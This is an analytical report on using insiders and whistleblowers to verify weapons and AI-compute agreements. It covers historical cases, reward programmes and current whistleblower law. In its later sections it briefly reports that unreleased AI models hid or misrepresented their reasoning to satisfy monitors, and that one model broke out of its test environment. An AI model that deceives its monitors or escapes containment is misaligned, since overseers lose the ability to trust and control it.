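The Soviet case shows that knowing a site's location helps inspectors little if the host can prepare for their visit. In January 1991, after long negotiation, a British and American team spent two weeks visiting four Biopreparat sites. Alibek, who still worked there, later testified that the Soviets had covered up the evidence as best they could. Davis recalled entering a steel chamber, which the hosts claimed they could not light, and finding dents in the door that suggested explosive tests. The hosts said workmen had made the dents with a hammer while fitting the door.

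Russia's military sites stayed closed. Davis (2014), in *The Elephant in the Room*, blames this partly on an early American agreement that visits should be reciprocal. Russia asked to see American facilities that it knew the United States would not open, and talks stalled in the mid-1990s. Yeltsin had admitted in 1992 that the programme broke the treaty, but Zilinskas notes that senior officials went back to denying it after Vladimir Putin became president. Two senior defectors proved that the programme had existed, but they could not establish whether it had ended.

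### Who found Natanz?

On 14 August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group, held a press conference in Washington about two secret nuclear sites, at Natanz and Arak. Gerami and Goldschmidt (2012) note in *The International Atomic Energy Agency's Decision to Find Iran in Non-Compliance, 2002–2006* that the American government had reportedly briefed the IAEA nearly three months earlier, although many accounts treat the press conference as a success for sources inside Iran.

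The arms-control analyst Jeffrey Lewis went further in Arms Control Wonk's *NCRI Did Not Discover Natanz* (2006). According to press reports he cites, American analysts had suspected an enrichment plant at Natanz for about a year, based on satellite images and purchasing records, and had given the IAEA its coordinates. Lewis believes someone then leaked the information to the exiles, who described Natanz as a plant for making nuclear fuel. It was built to enrich uranium, which a Washington research group first said publicly that December after studying commercial satellite images. The Christian Science Monitor's *Revelations from inside Iran* reports a widespread belief that Israeli intelligence supplied the exiles' evidence.

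A human source may still have helped to expose Natanz at an earlier stage. Lewis points to Urs Tinner, a member of the network through which the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan sold nuclear technology. According to a book by the journalist Ron Suskind, American intelligence recruited Tinner in the 1990s and left him in place to identify Khan's customers. If Tinner did help, the most useful insider was a foreign supplier whom Iran could neither watch nor arrest. The public evidence is inconclusive, so Natanz is weak support for the idea that citizens will expose their own state's secret programmes.

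Publicity from the press conference led to one of the most intensive inspections in the IAEA's history. The agency had received briefings about possible secret work in Iran since the early 1990s, but its inspectors needed Iran's permission to enter a suspected site. Even after the inspections began, the agency's governing board took more than two years to find Iran in breach of its obligations.

The same exile group was less reliable later. In 2004 it claimed that Iran aimed to have a bomb by mid-2005, which the Carnegie Endowment (2004) noted was two years earlier than Israeli estimates. Iran had no bomb by then. A verifier should judge each claim separately, even when the source has been right before.

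The wider nuclear record fits these cases. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), Mauricio Baker reviews verification since the 1960s and finds that the IAEA's standard inspections missed secret facilities in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria. Those inspections focused on declared sites, partly because the negotiators had assumed that national intelligence agencies would find the others. Baker concludes that the IAEA still learns about suspect sites mainly through voluntary tips from those agencies, and perhaps from whistleblowers. He considers the agencies' tips irreplaceable.

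After the failure in Iraq, many states accepted an Additional Protocol that lets inspectors visit a much wider range of places, generally at 24 hours' notice. Under it, the IAEA took samples at three suspected sites in Iran and found uranium particles that Iran struggled to explain. States had provided the tips for at least some of these visits. Baker argues that an accusation resting only on a government's tip would lack credibility, because the methods behind it are secret and the government may be biased. An inspection can supply evidence that other states will accept, provided the inspectors know where to go.

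### The source who lied

Curveball was the code name of Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi, an Iraqi engineer whose invented story helped to justify the 2003 invasion of Iraq. He sought asylum in Germany in 1999 and told German intelligence that he had worked on lorry-mounted laboratories in which Iraq made biological weapons. The Germans passed about a hundred reports of his claims to the United States. Colin Powell, the American secretary of state, described the laboratories to the United Nations Security Council in February 2003.

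After the invasion, investigators found no such laboratories. They also learned that Curveball's employer had dismissed him in 1995, about when he claimed to have started working on them. In 2011 he told *The Guardian* that he had made up the story to help bring down Saddam Hussein.

Curveball's account was detailed, and it fitted what analysts already feared. Iraq had hidden a biological weapons programme until 1995, and the Soviet Union had worked on mobile production equipment. After being too sceptical about biological weapons in the 1980s, governments had become too ready to believe in them. The Germans also restricted American access to Curveball. Only one American official met him before the war, and that official had doubts about him. A presidential commission found in 2005 that almost all American intelligence on the mobile laboratories came from Curveball. One of the few sources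 who seemed to support him had already been labelled a fabricator by American military intelligence, but analysts kept using that source's report.

Political leaders added to the error by leaving out the doubts. NTI quotes Senator John D. Rockefeller IV, who said in 2008 that the administration had presented intelligence as fact when it was "unsubstantiated, contradicted or even nonexistent".

Kamel had given a very different account in 1995. According to UNSCOM's *Note for the File* (1995), he told the inspectors that Iraq had destroyed its biological weapons and that "nothing remained". An inspector replied that they could find no traces of the destruction. Kamel also changed his account of the timing, saying first that the destruction happened after the inspections began and then that it happened before. Post-war investigators concluded that Iraq had destroyed its stocks years earlier.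 Governments had trusted an invented report of weapons over a true report, from a far better-placed source, that there were none. However, a claim that weapons are gone is much harder to check than a claim that they exist, because inspectors have to rule out the whole country instead of searching a place that the source may be able to name.

### How to test a source

A verifier can first check whether the person was in a position to know. Israel confirmed that Vanunu had worked at Dimona. Employment records would have cast doubt on Curveball's story if anyone had obtained them in time.

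Technical details offer another test, because they must agree with each other and with the laws of physics. The *Sunday Times* questioned Vanunu for four weeks and asked the nuclear physicist Frank Barnaby to look for scientific flaws in his account. Vanunu gave exact flow rates for the plant, from which experts calculated that it made about 40 kilograms of plutonium a year, enough for ten bombs. At that rate the plant could have supplied 200 bombs in its 20 years of operation, which matches the top of the scientists' estimate. Theodore Taylor, who had designed American nuclear weapons, examined the photographs and transcript and reached the same conclusion as Barnaby.

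These checks take time, and a source in hiding may not have much. Eurozine's *Mordechai Vanunu* describes how Vanunu grew annoyed with the newspaper's delay and began to go for walks alone in London. On one of them he met an Israeli agent who called herself Cindy and said she was an American tourist. She persuaded him to fly to Rome on 30 September 1986, five days before the story appeared. A verifier that checks such claims carefully has to protect the source while it does so.

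Interviewers can also test a source by asking about things they already know. In UNSCOM's interview with Kamel, an IAEA official showed him a document that was supposedly addressed to him and that the IAEA had judged to be fake. Kamel rejected it at once and pointed out mistakes, which supported both the IAEA's judgment and his own credibility. Later the chairman asked how many missile warheads Iraq had filled with biological agents. Kamel answered "very few", the chairman suggested 25, and Kamel agreed. His agreement added little, because Iraq had admitted to that number five days earlier and the chairman had supplied it.

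Agreement between sources is strong evidence only if they are independent. Soviet intelligence officers worried that the reports from the Manhattan Project were a trick, but Fuchs and Hall described the same bomb design without knowing about each other. But a verifier who counted the American briefing and the exiles' press conference about Natanz as two sources might have been counting one source twice. Many minor sources can help, although they bring more mistakes. Zilinskas describes how German intelligence questioned Soviet prisoners of war about biological weapons in the 1940s and got a great deal of information, some of it wrong but much of it worthwhile.

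The most direct test is to visit the place the source described. United Nations inspectors went to Curveball's alleged site shortly before the war and found a wall where he had said lorries drove in and out. This badly undermined his story, but the governments planning the invasion did not change their minds.

### The programmes nobody exposed

All the programmes in the table eventually became known, so they cannot show how often people expose a secret programme. If insiders had revealed ten programmes and another ten had stayed secret, historians would know only about the first ten and might think exposure was almost certain. The average time to exposure has the same flaw, because it leaves out every programme that is still hidden, and those are likely to be the best concealed.

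Baker acknowledges this problem but gives two reasons to think few nuclear programmes have stayed completely secret. A state that wants nuclear weapons for deterrence or prestige has to let others know about them. New leaders or changed incentives can also lead a state to reveal an old programme, as happened to varying degrees in South Africa, Brazil, Yugoslavia and Libya.

These reasons are weaker outside the nuclear field. The Soviet Union could not boast about its biological weapons without admitting that it had broken a treaty. The operator of a hidden computing project would be in a similar position, and could use its AI systems for research or cyber attacks without announcing that they existed. Even among the ten states that have built nuclear weapons, Israel and South Africa were slow to say so.

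The public record probably also undercounts the insiders who have helped intelligence agencies, because the agencies protect their sources. Officials may credit a discovery to satellites or purchasing records when a person told them where to look. Some governments may have dropped a secret project early, or never started one, because they expected someone to talk.

Hidden AI work may be harder to expose than any of these programmes. Scher (2026) proposes in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that intelligence agencies search for covert AI research with the methods they once used against covert weapons programmes. But he notes that only its chips and data centres leave a notable physical trace, and that research needs relatively few chips. About half of the new techniques behind two leading AI models that he discusses took fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop. Western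 governments needed a defector to tell them what Biopreparat was, even though it had 52 sites and tens of thousands of staff.

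## What makes employees report wrongdoing, and do protection and payment help?

Very few people who worked on secret weapons programmes told outsiders about them. There is much more evidence on people who report fraud, safety violations and other misconduct at companies and government agencies. This evidence gives some idea of why people report and whether a verifier could persuade more people to do so.

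### Thirty well-known whistleblowers

Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, set out to help governments design an office that would take reports of AI violations. They drew 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American group that supports whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. For each case, Beri used interviews and news reports to fill in 58 fields about the person, the organisation, the wrongdoing and the motives. Many results are ranges because the evidence was incomplete, with every unclear case counted as a "no" for the low figure and a "yes" for the high figure.

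The typical whistleblower among the 30 was a well-educated person in their mid-forties who was doing well at a large organisation. At least 90 percent were insiders, and about four in five of those were mid-level employees or executives. At least two-thirds made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing. Half complained inside the organisation first, but at least 83 percent eventually went to an outside body. An internal complaint about a hidden computing project would warn the people hiding it, who could then isolate the employee before any verifier heard the complaint.

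At least 87 percent of the whistleblowers had moral motives, often mixed with others. At least a third had a grudge, and money was a motive in 27 percent of cases. Before reporting, at least 47 percent faced social pressure to stay quiet, 43 percent feared retaliation and 40 percent doubted anyone would act on their report. Between 57 and 67 percent suffered retaliation. Employers unjustly dismissed at least 20 percent, and at least 13 percent received death threats.

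All of these cases are famous, and in all of them the report succeeded. That affects each finding differently.

| Finding | Likely effect of sampling famous, successful cases |
|---|---|
| At least 90% were insiders | May be too high; the US Securities and Exchange Commission puts the share among its own whistleblowers at 62% |
| At least 87% had moral motives | May be too high, because sympathetic people make better stories |
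| Money played a part in 27% | Probably too low as a guide to what rewards could do, because only four of the 30 used a channel that could have paid them |
| 57–67% suffered retaliation | Unclear; retaliation attracts publicity, but the lists omit people whose employers silenced them |
| 13% sought anonymity | Too low, because people who stay anonymous seldom become famous |
| Ongoing wrongdoing lasted a median of three years | Probably too short, because the lists omit wrongdoing that nobody exposed |

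The figure for duration comes from only 19 cases. Their mean was about seven years, and the longest lasted 38.

Beri and Baker defend the finding on moral motives by noting that they compared several accounts of each case rather than relying on the whistleblower's own. Even if the finding is right, it does not explain why these people spoke and their colleagues did not, since many of the colleagues may have had the same moral concerns. The cases also cannot supply a leak rate, because they do not show how many other people knew each secret and kept quiet.

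A fifth of the 30 people in the sample came from intelligence, the field most like a secret government project. Only four people sought anonymity, and two of them, Chelsea Manning and Reality Winner, lost it. Both had leaked American government secrets and went to prison.

### Who detects corporate fraud

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) started from frauds instead of whistleblowers, so they could estimate how often employees expose them. They studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004, and read about 800 news articles per case to identify who first exposed it. The company itself exposed the fraud in about 30 percent of cases, usually after a change of management or a financial crisis.

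Employees exposed 17 percent of the remaining 152 frauds, more than any other group. Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, exposed 14.5 percent. Industry regulators and the media each exposed 13 percent, and auditors 10.5 percent. Most of these groups would find it harder to expose a secret government computing project, which has no share price and publishes no accounts. Employees might therefore make a larger share of the discoveries, but there would probably be fewer discoveries overall.

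In 37 percent of the cases, the employee concealed their identity. Of those who gave their names, 82 percent alleged that, because they spoke up, they had lost their job, left under pressure or had their responsibilities significantly changed.

In 2002 Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which strengthened protection against dismissal for people who report fraud at listed companies. The share of detected frauds that employees exposed then fell from 18 to 13 percent, and Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that the new protection encouraged anyone to report. They suggest that job protection helps little if colleagues shun the person who reported, and not at all if the company goes bankrupt. But this is a weak test of legal protection, because the data end two years after the law passed. Over the same period the auditors' share also rose from 6 to 24 percent, which would have reduced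 the employees' share even if just as many employees had come forward.

### How reward programmes work

The evidence for payment is stronger. American healthcare companies do a lot of business with the government, so their employees can often claim a reward for exposing fraud. Employees exposed 41 percent of the healthcare frauds that Dyck and colleagues studied, compared with 14 percent in other industries. The gap remained after they accounted for how heavily each industry was regulated and how hierarchical its companies were.

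These rewards come from the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue on the government's behalf when someone has defrauded it. The court keeps the suit secret while the Justice Department investigates and decides whether to join. A successful suit can recover up to three times the value of the false claims. The whistleblower receives 15 to 25 percent of the money if the government joined and 25 to 30 percent if it did not.

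Whistleblowers filed a record 1,297 suits under the False Claims Act in fiscal year 2025, according to the Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*. Settlements and judgments in these and earlier whistleblower suits exceeded $5.3 billion that year. The Anti-Fraud Coalition's *Fiscal Year 2025 Numbers at a Glance* (2026) points out that the government may not collect all of the $6.8 billion total for False Claims Act cases, because it includes a $1.6 billion judgment that was still under appeal. A federal judge in Florida ruled that whistleblower suits under the Act were unconstitutional. An appeals court overturned that ruling on 1 September 2026 but left other constitutional objections open, according to Law360's *11th Circ. FCA Qui Tam Revival Queues Up Next Challenges*.

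The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, runs a programme in which whistleblowers send it tips and leave the enforcement to the agency. If a tip is voluntary and original, and leads to penalties of more than $1 million, the whistleblower receives 10 to 30 percent of the money collected. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) records awards of just over $60 million to 48 people, down from about $600 million two years earlier. Wang (2026), in *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size*, counted $88 million in awards by 10 August 2026, nearly 90 percent of which went to three people. Awards vary so much that a potential whistleblower cannot easily predict the payment.

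### Do larger rewards produce more reports?

The best causal evidence comes from *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021), a study of more than 5,000 False Claims Act suits filed between 1994 and 2012. Three decisions by American federal appeals courts increased what whistleblowers could expect to gain. Because such decisions bind only the lower courts in each appeals court's own region, the researchers could compare the affected districts with the rest of the country.

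After these decisions, the affected courts received 6.9 percent more suits. The Justice Department investigated the average suit 36.5 percent longer. The share of suits it joined and the share that settled each rose by about 3 percent. The extra money therefore seems to have brought in useful information. But the increase in suits was modest, and the study measured the effect of improving an existing reward, which may differ from the effect of introducing one.

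Dey and colleagues also found that reporting cost people less than earlier work had suggested. Whistleblowers earned $5,500 to $6,500 a year less than similar colleagues, while the expected reward was about $140,000, enough to cover more than 20 years of lost income. The reward figure is an average, though, and an earlier version of the study, *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (2019), found that only 30 percent of suits ended in a settlement. Senior AI researchers would also have far more to lose than most people in the sample.

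Rewards can also prevent violations, because managers who expect to be reported may decide not to break the rules. In *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?*, Leder-Luis (2023) examined four groups of successful suits over fraud against Medicare, the American public health insurance programme for older and disabled people. He compared spending on the treatments named in the suits with spending on a weighted mix of similar treatments that no suit had affected. Settlements of $1.9 billion were followed by savings of about $18.9 billion over five years. But he chose some of the largest successful suits, and the ratio of savings to settlements varied widely between the four groups.

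The SEC programme is harder to assess because it applied to all listed American companies at almost the same time. To get around this, the accounting researchers Berger and Lee studied companies that state whistleblower laws had not already covered. After the programme began, these companies' scores on a standard measure of fraud risk fell by up to 22 percent, according to Chicago Booth's *Do Whistleblowing Laws Work?*. The score is calculated from company accounts, so it measures fraud only indirectly.

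### Objections to paying people

Rotblat feared that payment would attract false reports. It could also weaken the moral motives that seem to drive most whistleblowers. Beri and Baker cite a review of experiments that found conflicting evidence on whether this happens, but found that rewards make people more likely to report overall. They also cite a study of whistleblowers who had sued pharmaceutical companies under the False Claims Act. These whistleblowers stood to gain a lot of money, but the motives they mentioned most were integrity, justice and altruism. People may flatter themselves when they describe their motives, but there is little sign that rewards reduce reporting.

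Weak tips are a more practical problem. The SEC received about 27,000 tips in fiscal 2025, and two people sent about 12,000 of them. Beri and Baker cite an estimate that only 30 to 50 employees sort through the tips, which would mean at least 540 tips each per year. But Dyck and colleagues found that a smaller share of lawsuits was frivolous in healthcare, where rewards are common, than in other industries.

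The legal scholars Casey and Niblett argue that the False Claims Act discourages weak claims by making whistleblowers bear costs if they lose. In their model, raising those costs and lowering rewards can often improve enforcement. This would not suit every source on a hidden computing project. An employee who could go to prison for reporting already takes a large risk, and adding costs would mainly deter honest people. A source who is safely abroad risks much less and has more reason to invent a story, as Curveball did. A verifier could wait to pay such sources until an inspection had confirmed their claims.

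Rewards may also encourage people to wait. If the award is a share of the penalty, and the penalty grows with the offence, an employee could earn more by letting the offence continue. In an experiment by Scheetz and Wall, office workers and managers who knew about the SEC's rewards appeared more inclined to delay. Some were confused about whether the award depended on the size of the fraud or the penalty. The SEC tries to discourage waiting by paying less to people who delay unreasonably, and it reduced eight awards for that reason in fiscal 2025.

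Delay would be especially harmful with a hidden computing project. A large project could exceed the lowest of the proposed training caps within days, so even a prompt report might come too late to stop one training run, though it could still stop the next. An award that started at a fixed amount and shrank with every month after the employee learned of the violation would avoid rewarding delay.

### A share of nothing

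According to Leder-Luis, a whistleblower who cares only about money has reason to sue if the chance of winning, multiplied by their share of the recovery, is worth more than the cost of suing. Suppose an AI company hid a facility and faced a $100 million fine. With a 30 percent chance of success and a 20 percent share, a report would be worth $6 million on average to the whistleblower. If there is no fine, the reward is zero whatever the percentage.

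In fiscal 2025, even the SEC's programme paid nothing to a whistleblower it had granted an award, because the agency had collected nothing from the offender. The whistleblower had identified key witnesses and documents and saved the agency's staff a great deal of time.

A government that runs a secret computing project will not fine itself, and a foreign verifier would struggle to collect a fine from it. Other countries could impose trade sanctions, which might cost the government far more than a fine, but sanctions do not raise money for the verifier to share with a reporter. Rewards set as a percentage of a fine therefore suit violations by companies. They might also help expose a state project indirectly, through foreign suppliers of chips, cooling equipment or construction services that can be fined.

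To reward the state's own employees, the verifier would need to promise a fixed sum and have the money ready. The million-dollar reward Szilard proposed in 1961 would be worth more than $10 million today. The SEC pays its awards from a separate fund, which held about $319 million at the end of fiscal 2025, but it finances that fund from penalties. Member states would have to pay into an international fund directly.

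A fixed reward would need its own safeguard against fraud. Beri and Baker advise governments to keep rewards below the penalty, because otherwise an employer and an employee could agree to break the rules, pay the fine, collect the reward and split the difference. Without a fine, the verifier could prevent such fraud by rewarding only reports of facilities that cost much more to build than the reward.

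Money is also of little use to someone who cannot leave the country. Beri and Baker recommend witness protection for people threatened with violence, and American visas for foreigners who report violations abroad. An employee of a secret state project might care more about getting their whole family out safely than about the size of the payment.

### How AI companies have kept staff quiet

Employers can also use money to discourage reporting. In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an agreement that barred them from ever criticising the company or mentioning that the agreement existed. Those who refused could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned as part of their pay.

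Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance at OpenAI, resigned that spring and refused to sign. He expected the refusal to cost him equity that made up about 85 percent of his family's wealth. After the report appeared, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised and said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. OpenAI then released former employees from the agreements, and Kokotajlo kept his stake.

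The threat may have worked without OpenAI carrying it out, since former employees had to decide whether to speak before they knew what would happen. Rewards for reporting on AI companies would have to outweigh this kind of loss. For an employee with several million dollars in equity, the average False Claims Act reward of $140,000 would make little difference. Beri and Baker therefore suggest paying AI whistleblowers a larger share than the SEC's 10 to 30 percent, unless the penalties are large enough to make a larger share unnecessary.

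In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other people published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven of the 13 signatories were current or former OpenAI employees, and the other two had ties to Google DeepMind. They asked AI companies to stop using agreements that prevent criticism about risks, and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent organisation. They also asked companies not to punish employees who went public after other channels had failed.

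The letter argued that ordinary whistleblower protections were insufficient because they focus on illegal activity, and many of the risks from AI were not yet regulated. A legal duty to declare large computing facilities would partly solve this problem, since hiding one would then be illegal. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names. Most of those who signed openly had already left the company they were worried about, much like the scientists and technicians who exposed weapons programmes.

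### Speaking without names

Employees of AI companies have since disclosed more while still in their jobs. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen unnamed sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. The sources described unreleased models that were far more powerful than the public ones and difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some of these models reportedly hid their reasoning or gave misleading accounts of it to satisfy the people monitoring them. The sources disagreed about whether the problem could be fixed, and some thought the companies should stop training new models.

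Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic denied having such models. OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

The article shows that many people close to a valuable project will talk to a reporter without a reward if they are worried enough and can stay anonymous. The number of sources also made the account more credible than a single complaint would have been, although readers cannot check how independent the sources were.

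But these sources were not exposing a hidden computing project. The companies had already shown the public what some unreleased models could do, for example when an Anthropic mathematician used one to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The sources described general dangers and internal arguments, while a verifier looking for an undeclared facility would need to know where it was and roughly how many chips it held. Revealing such details is riskier because fewer people know them, so the employer can more easily work out who talked. The sources also worked in or around private companies in a country with a free press. If a government ran the same research as a classified project, it could prosecute them for these conversations.

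## Which laws now protect or pay someone who reports a hidden computing project?

Suppose a technician working for an AI company's maintenance contractor finds 5,000 H100-equivalents running in a warehouse the company has never declared. The technician might lose their job for reporting it. Whether the law would help them depends largely on whether hiding the chips is illegal.

In most places it is not. President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to tell the American government the location and computing power of their largest clusters, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. It applied only above 10^20 operations per second, or about 50,000 H100-equivalents, so it would not have covered this warehouse. The European Union requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their energy use and other details every year. The warehouse would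 draw about 5 megawatts, ten times that threshold. But the rule is meant to save energy, not to count AI chips, and it exempts sites that serve only defence or civil protection.

An agreement to limit computing would presumably lead to national laws requiring declarations. The table covers the case where such a law applied to the warehouse. The last row applies only if someone had smuggled the chips.

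| Law | Status | Does it protect the technician? | What must the technician believe or provide? | Who may receive the report? | Remedy for retaliation | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California: SB 53 and the general whistleblower law | In force | Probably against the maintenance firm, but not against the AI company | Reasonable cause to believe that someone broke the law | A government agency or a manager | Damages and court orders; a fine of up to $10,000 | None |
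| New York: section 740 of the Labor Law | In force | Probably against the maintenance firm | Reasonable belief in a violation or a serious public danger | Usually the employer first, then a public body | Reinstatement, lost pay, sometimes punitive damages | None |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | In force; extended to the AI Act in August 2026 | Yes | Reasonable grounds to believe the information is true | The company, a national authority or the EU's AI Office; the public in limited cases | Compensation; the employer must justify its action | None required |
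| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Proposed | Probably against the maintenance firm | Reasonable belief in a violation or a serious public danger | Federal officials, Congress or a manager | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages | None |
| US Stop Stealing our Chips Act | Passed by the Senate in May 2026 | Yes | Original, credible information about an illegal export | The US Commerce Department | Protection against retaliation | 10–30% of the fine |

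### California

SB 53, which California's governor signed in September 2025, sets safety and transparency rules for companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research organisation LawAI, explains that the law gives its broadest protection to "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a model escaping control and injuring someone. They can report a catastrophic risk even if nobody has broken the law.

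The technician is not a covered employee, because they work for another company and maintain machines. It is unclear who qualifies even inside an AI company. LawAI suggests the definition might include everyone who works on information security, or only a few members of the safety team, and that a court may have to decide. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments to the bill narrowed who was eligible and weakened the safeguards.

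A covered employee would also struggle to report the warehouse as a catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also give expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, commit a cyber attack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade its developer's or user's control. Someone who finds a room full of chips may not know which model the chips are running or whether it could do any of this.

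An older law, section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, is more useful to the technician. It protects any employee who tells a government agency about something they have reasonable cause to believe is illegal, and SB 53 leaves it in place. The technician could therefore report a breach of a declaration law and would probably have a claim against the maintenance firm if it dismissed them. But the AI company, which is not their employer, could ban them from its sites or end the firm's contract, and California's whistleblower laws do not extend to contractors. LawAI thinks contractors who work full-time for one company over a long period might persuade a court to treat them as its employees.

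SB 53 may also give employees a violation to report where no declaration law exists. It forbids the largest developers from making materially false statements about catastrophic risks from their models or about how they manage those risks. If a company published a safety framework that was supposed to cover all its training but secretly trained a dangerous model in the warehouse, an employee who knew both facts could report the false statement, though the technician would probably know only about the warehouse.

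Whether SB 53 applies also depends on how much computing the developer has used for training. At a third of peak speed, 5,000 H100-equivalents would take almost a year to reach the threshold of 10^26 operations. A company that had already trained a model that large elsewhere would be subject to SB 53 from the start, but a new company might stay below the threshold for months. In January 2026, LawAI knew of only two companies that had publicly passed the threshold, OpenAI and xAI.

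An employee who sues for retaliation must show that their report contributed to the employer's action against them. The employer must then prove that it would have acted the same way without the report. This helps employees because employers rarely admit to retaliating. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated and accused her of discriminating against a male colleague. She denies the accusation, and outsiders cannot easily tell which account is right.

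California can fine an employer up to $10,000 for retaliation. That would hardly deter a large developer, which SB 53 defines as one with more than $500 million in annual revenue, although the employee could win much more in damages. LawAI also criticises the lack of confidentiality in reporting to the state. One limited safeguard, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, is that officials must keep a caller's identity confidential during the initial review of a call to the Attorney General's whistleblower hotline. A technician who was one of only five people with access to the warehouse would need secrecy for much longer.

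### New York

New York's general whistleblower law, section 740 of the Labor Law, covers current and former employees and individual independent contractors. It protects people who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of any law or a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. LawAI notes that such a danger can include significant harm to a single person, which is far below California's threshold of 50 people.

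If hiding the warehouse was legal, the technician would still have to explain why it was dangerous. Thousands of unexplained chips do not by themselves threaten anyone's health, but evidence that they were running a model that had attacked hospital computers would probably be enough to show danger.

New York also expects employees to make a good-faith effort to tell their employer before they go to a public body, and doing so could warn the warehouse's operator. The law makes an exception when the employee reasonably believes that telling a supervisor would lead to destruction of evidence or other concealment. The technician could probably rely on that exception, but would have to know about it before deciding whom to tell.

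### The European Union

The EU Whistleblower Directive of 2019 fits this technician best. It explicitly protects people who work for contractors, subcontractors and suppliers, as well as job applicants and former staff. It also protects relatives and colleagues who might suffer retaliation at work. LawAI notes that SB 53 does not protect family members, which matters around San Francisco because both members of a couple often work in AI.

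The technician must have reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true and that the directive covers it. They can go to a public authority without first telling the company. They can also go to the press if the authority fails to act in time, or if there is an imminent danger to the public or a high risk of retaliation. If the employer then punishes them, it has to prove that it had another reason. The directive leaves the details of compensation to each member state and does not require rewards.

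Since 2 August 2026 the directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises the most capable general-purpose models, opened an online channel for whistleblowers in November 2025. People can use it anonymously in any official EU language. Officials can still send them questions, such as which building the chips are in or how the technician got access, which makes an anonymous report more useful.

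The AI Act requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model has passed, or will pass, 10^25 operations in training, but it does not require companies to declare chips. The warehouse could reach that number in about five weeks. But the Act mainly governs models that companies put on the European market and exempts research and development before then, so a company that trained a model in secret and used it only for its own research might not have to notify anyone. The technician could still have protection if they reasonably but wrongly believed that the Act applied.

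### Proposals in Congress

The United States has no general whistleblower law for private employees. Federal law protects government staff who report a "substantial and specific" danger, but most protections for private workers cover particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as securities fraud. Sayidali and colleagues give the example of an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment in 2026 and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They say it is unclear whether current law would have protected an employee who warned the government about that risk in advance.

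The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would extend the government standard to people who work on AI. According to Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, the bill would cover current and former employees and independent contractors, who would not have to prove that anyone had broken the law. The National Whistleblower Center, an American advocacy group, says employers could not use a contract or a mandatory arbitration clause to take these rights away.

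The bill defines an employer broadly enough to include the maintenance firm, but it is less clear what would happen if the AI company retaliated against another firm's employee. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, warn that the bill could leave out evaluators who test models under contract to AI companies. A technician from an outside firm could have the same problem. They also warn that the bill might not protect employees who report violations of state AI laws. If only California required the warehouse's declaration, the technician might therefore need to rely on California's law.

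A worker who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Labor Department. According to Congress Docket, a website that tracks bills, the worker could go to court if the department had not made a final decision within 180 days. That wait could be too long for foreign staff. An engineer on an H-1B visa, which many American technology companies use to hire from abroad, usually has at most 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country.

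In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues wrote in August that this gave the proposal its best chance of reaching a vote. They also say the amendment extended protection to contractors, although the original bill already mentioned independent contractors. The bill and the amendment will each lapse if Congress has not passed them by 3 January 2027, when its current session ends.

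The Great American AI Act, a draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June, would also protect whistleblowers. The Office of Representative Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) describes the aim as turning the leading state rules against retaliation into national ones. If Congress copied California's definition of a covered employee, the law would still not cover the technician. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft would also restrict state AI laws for three years.

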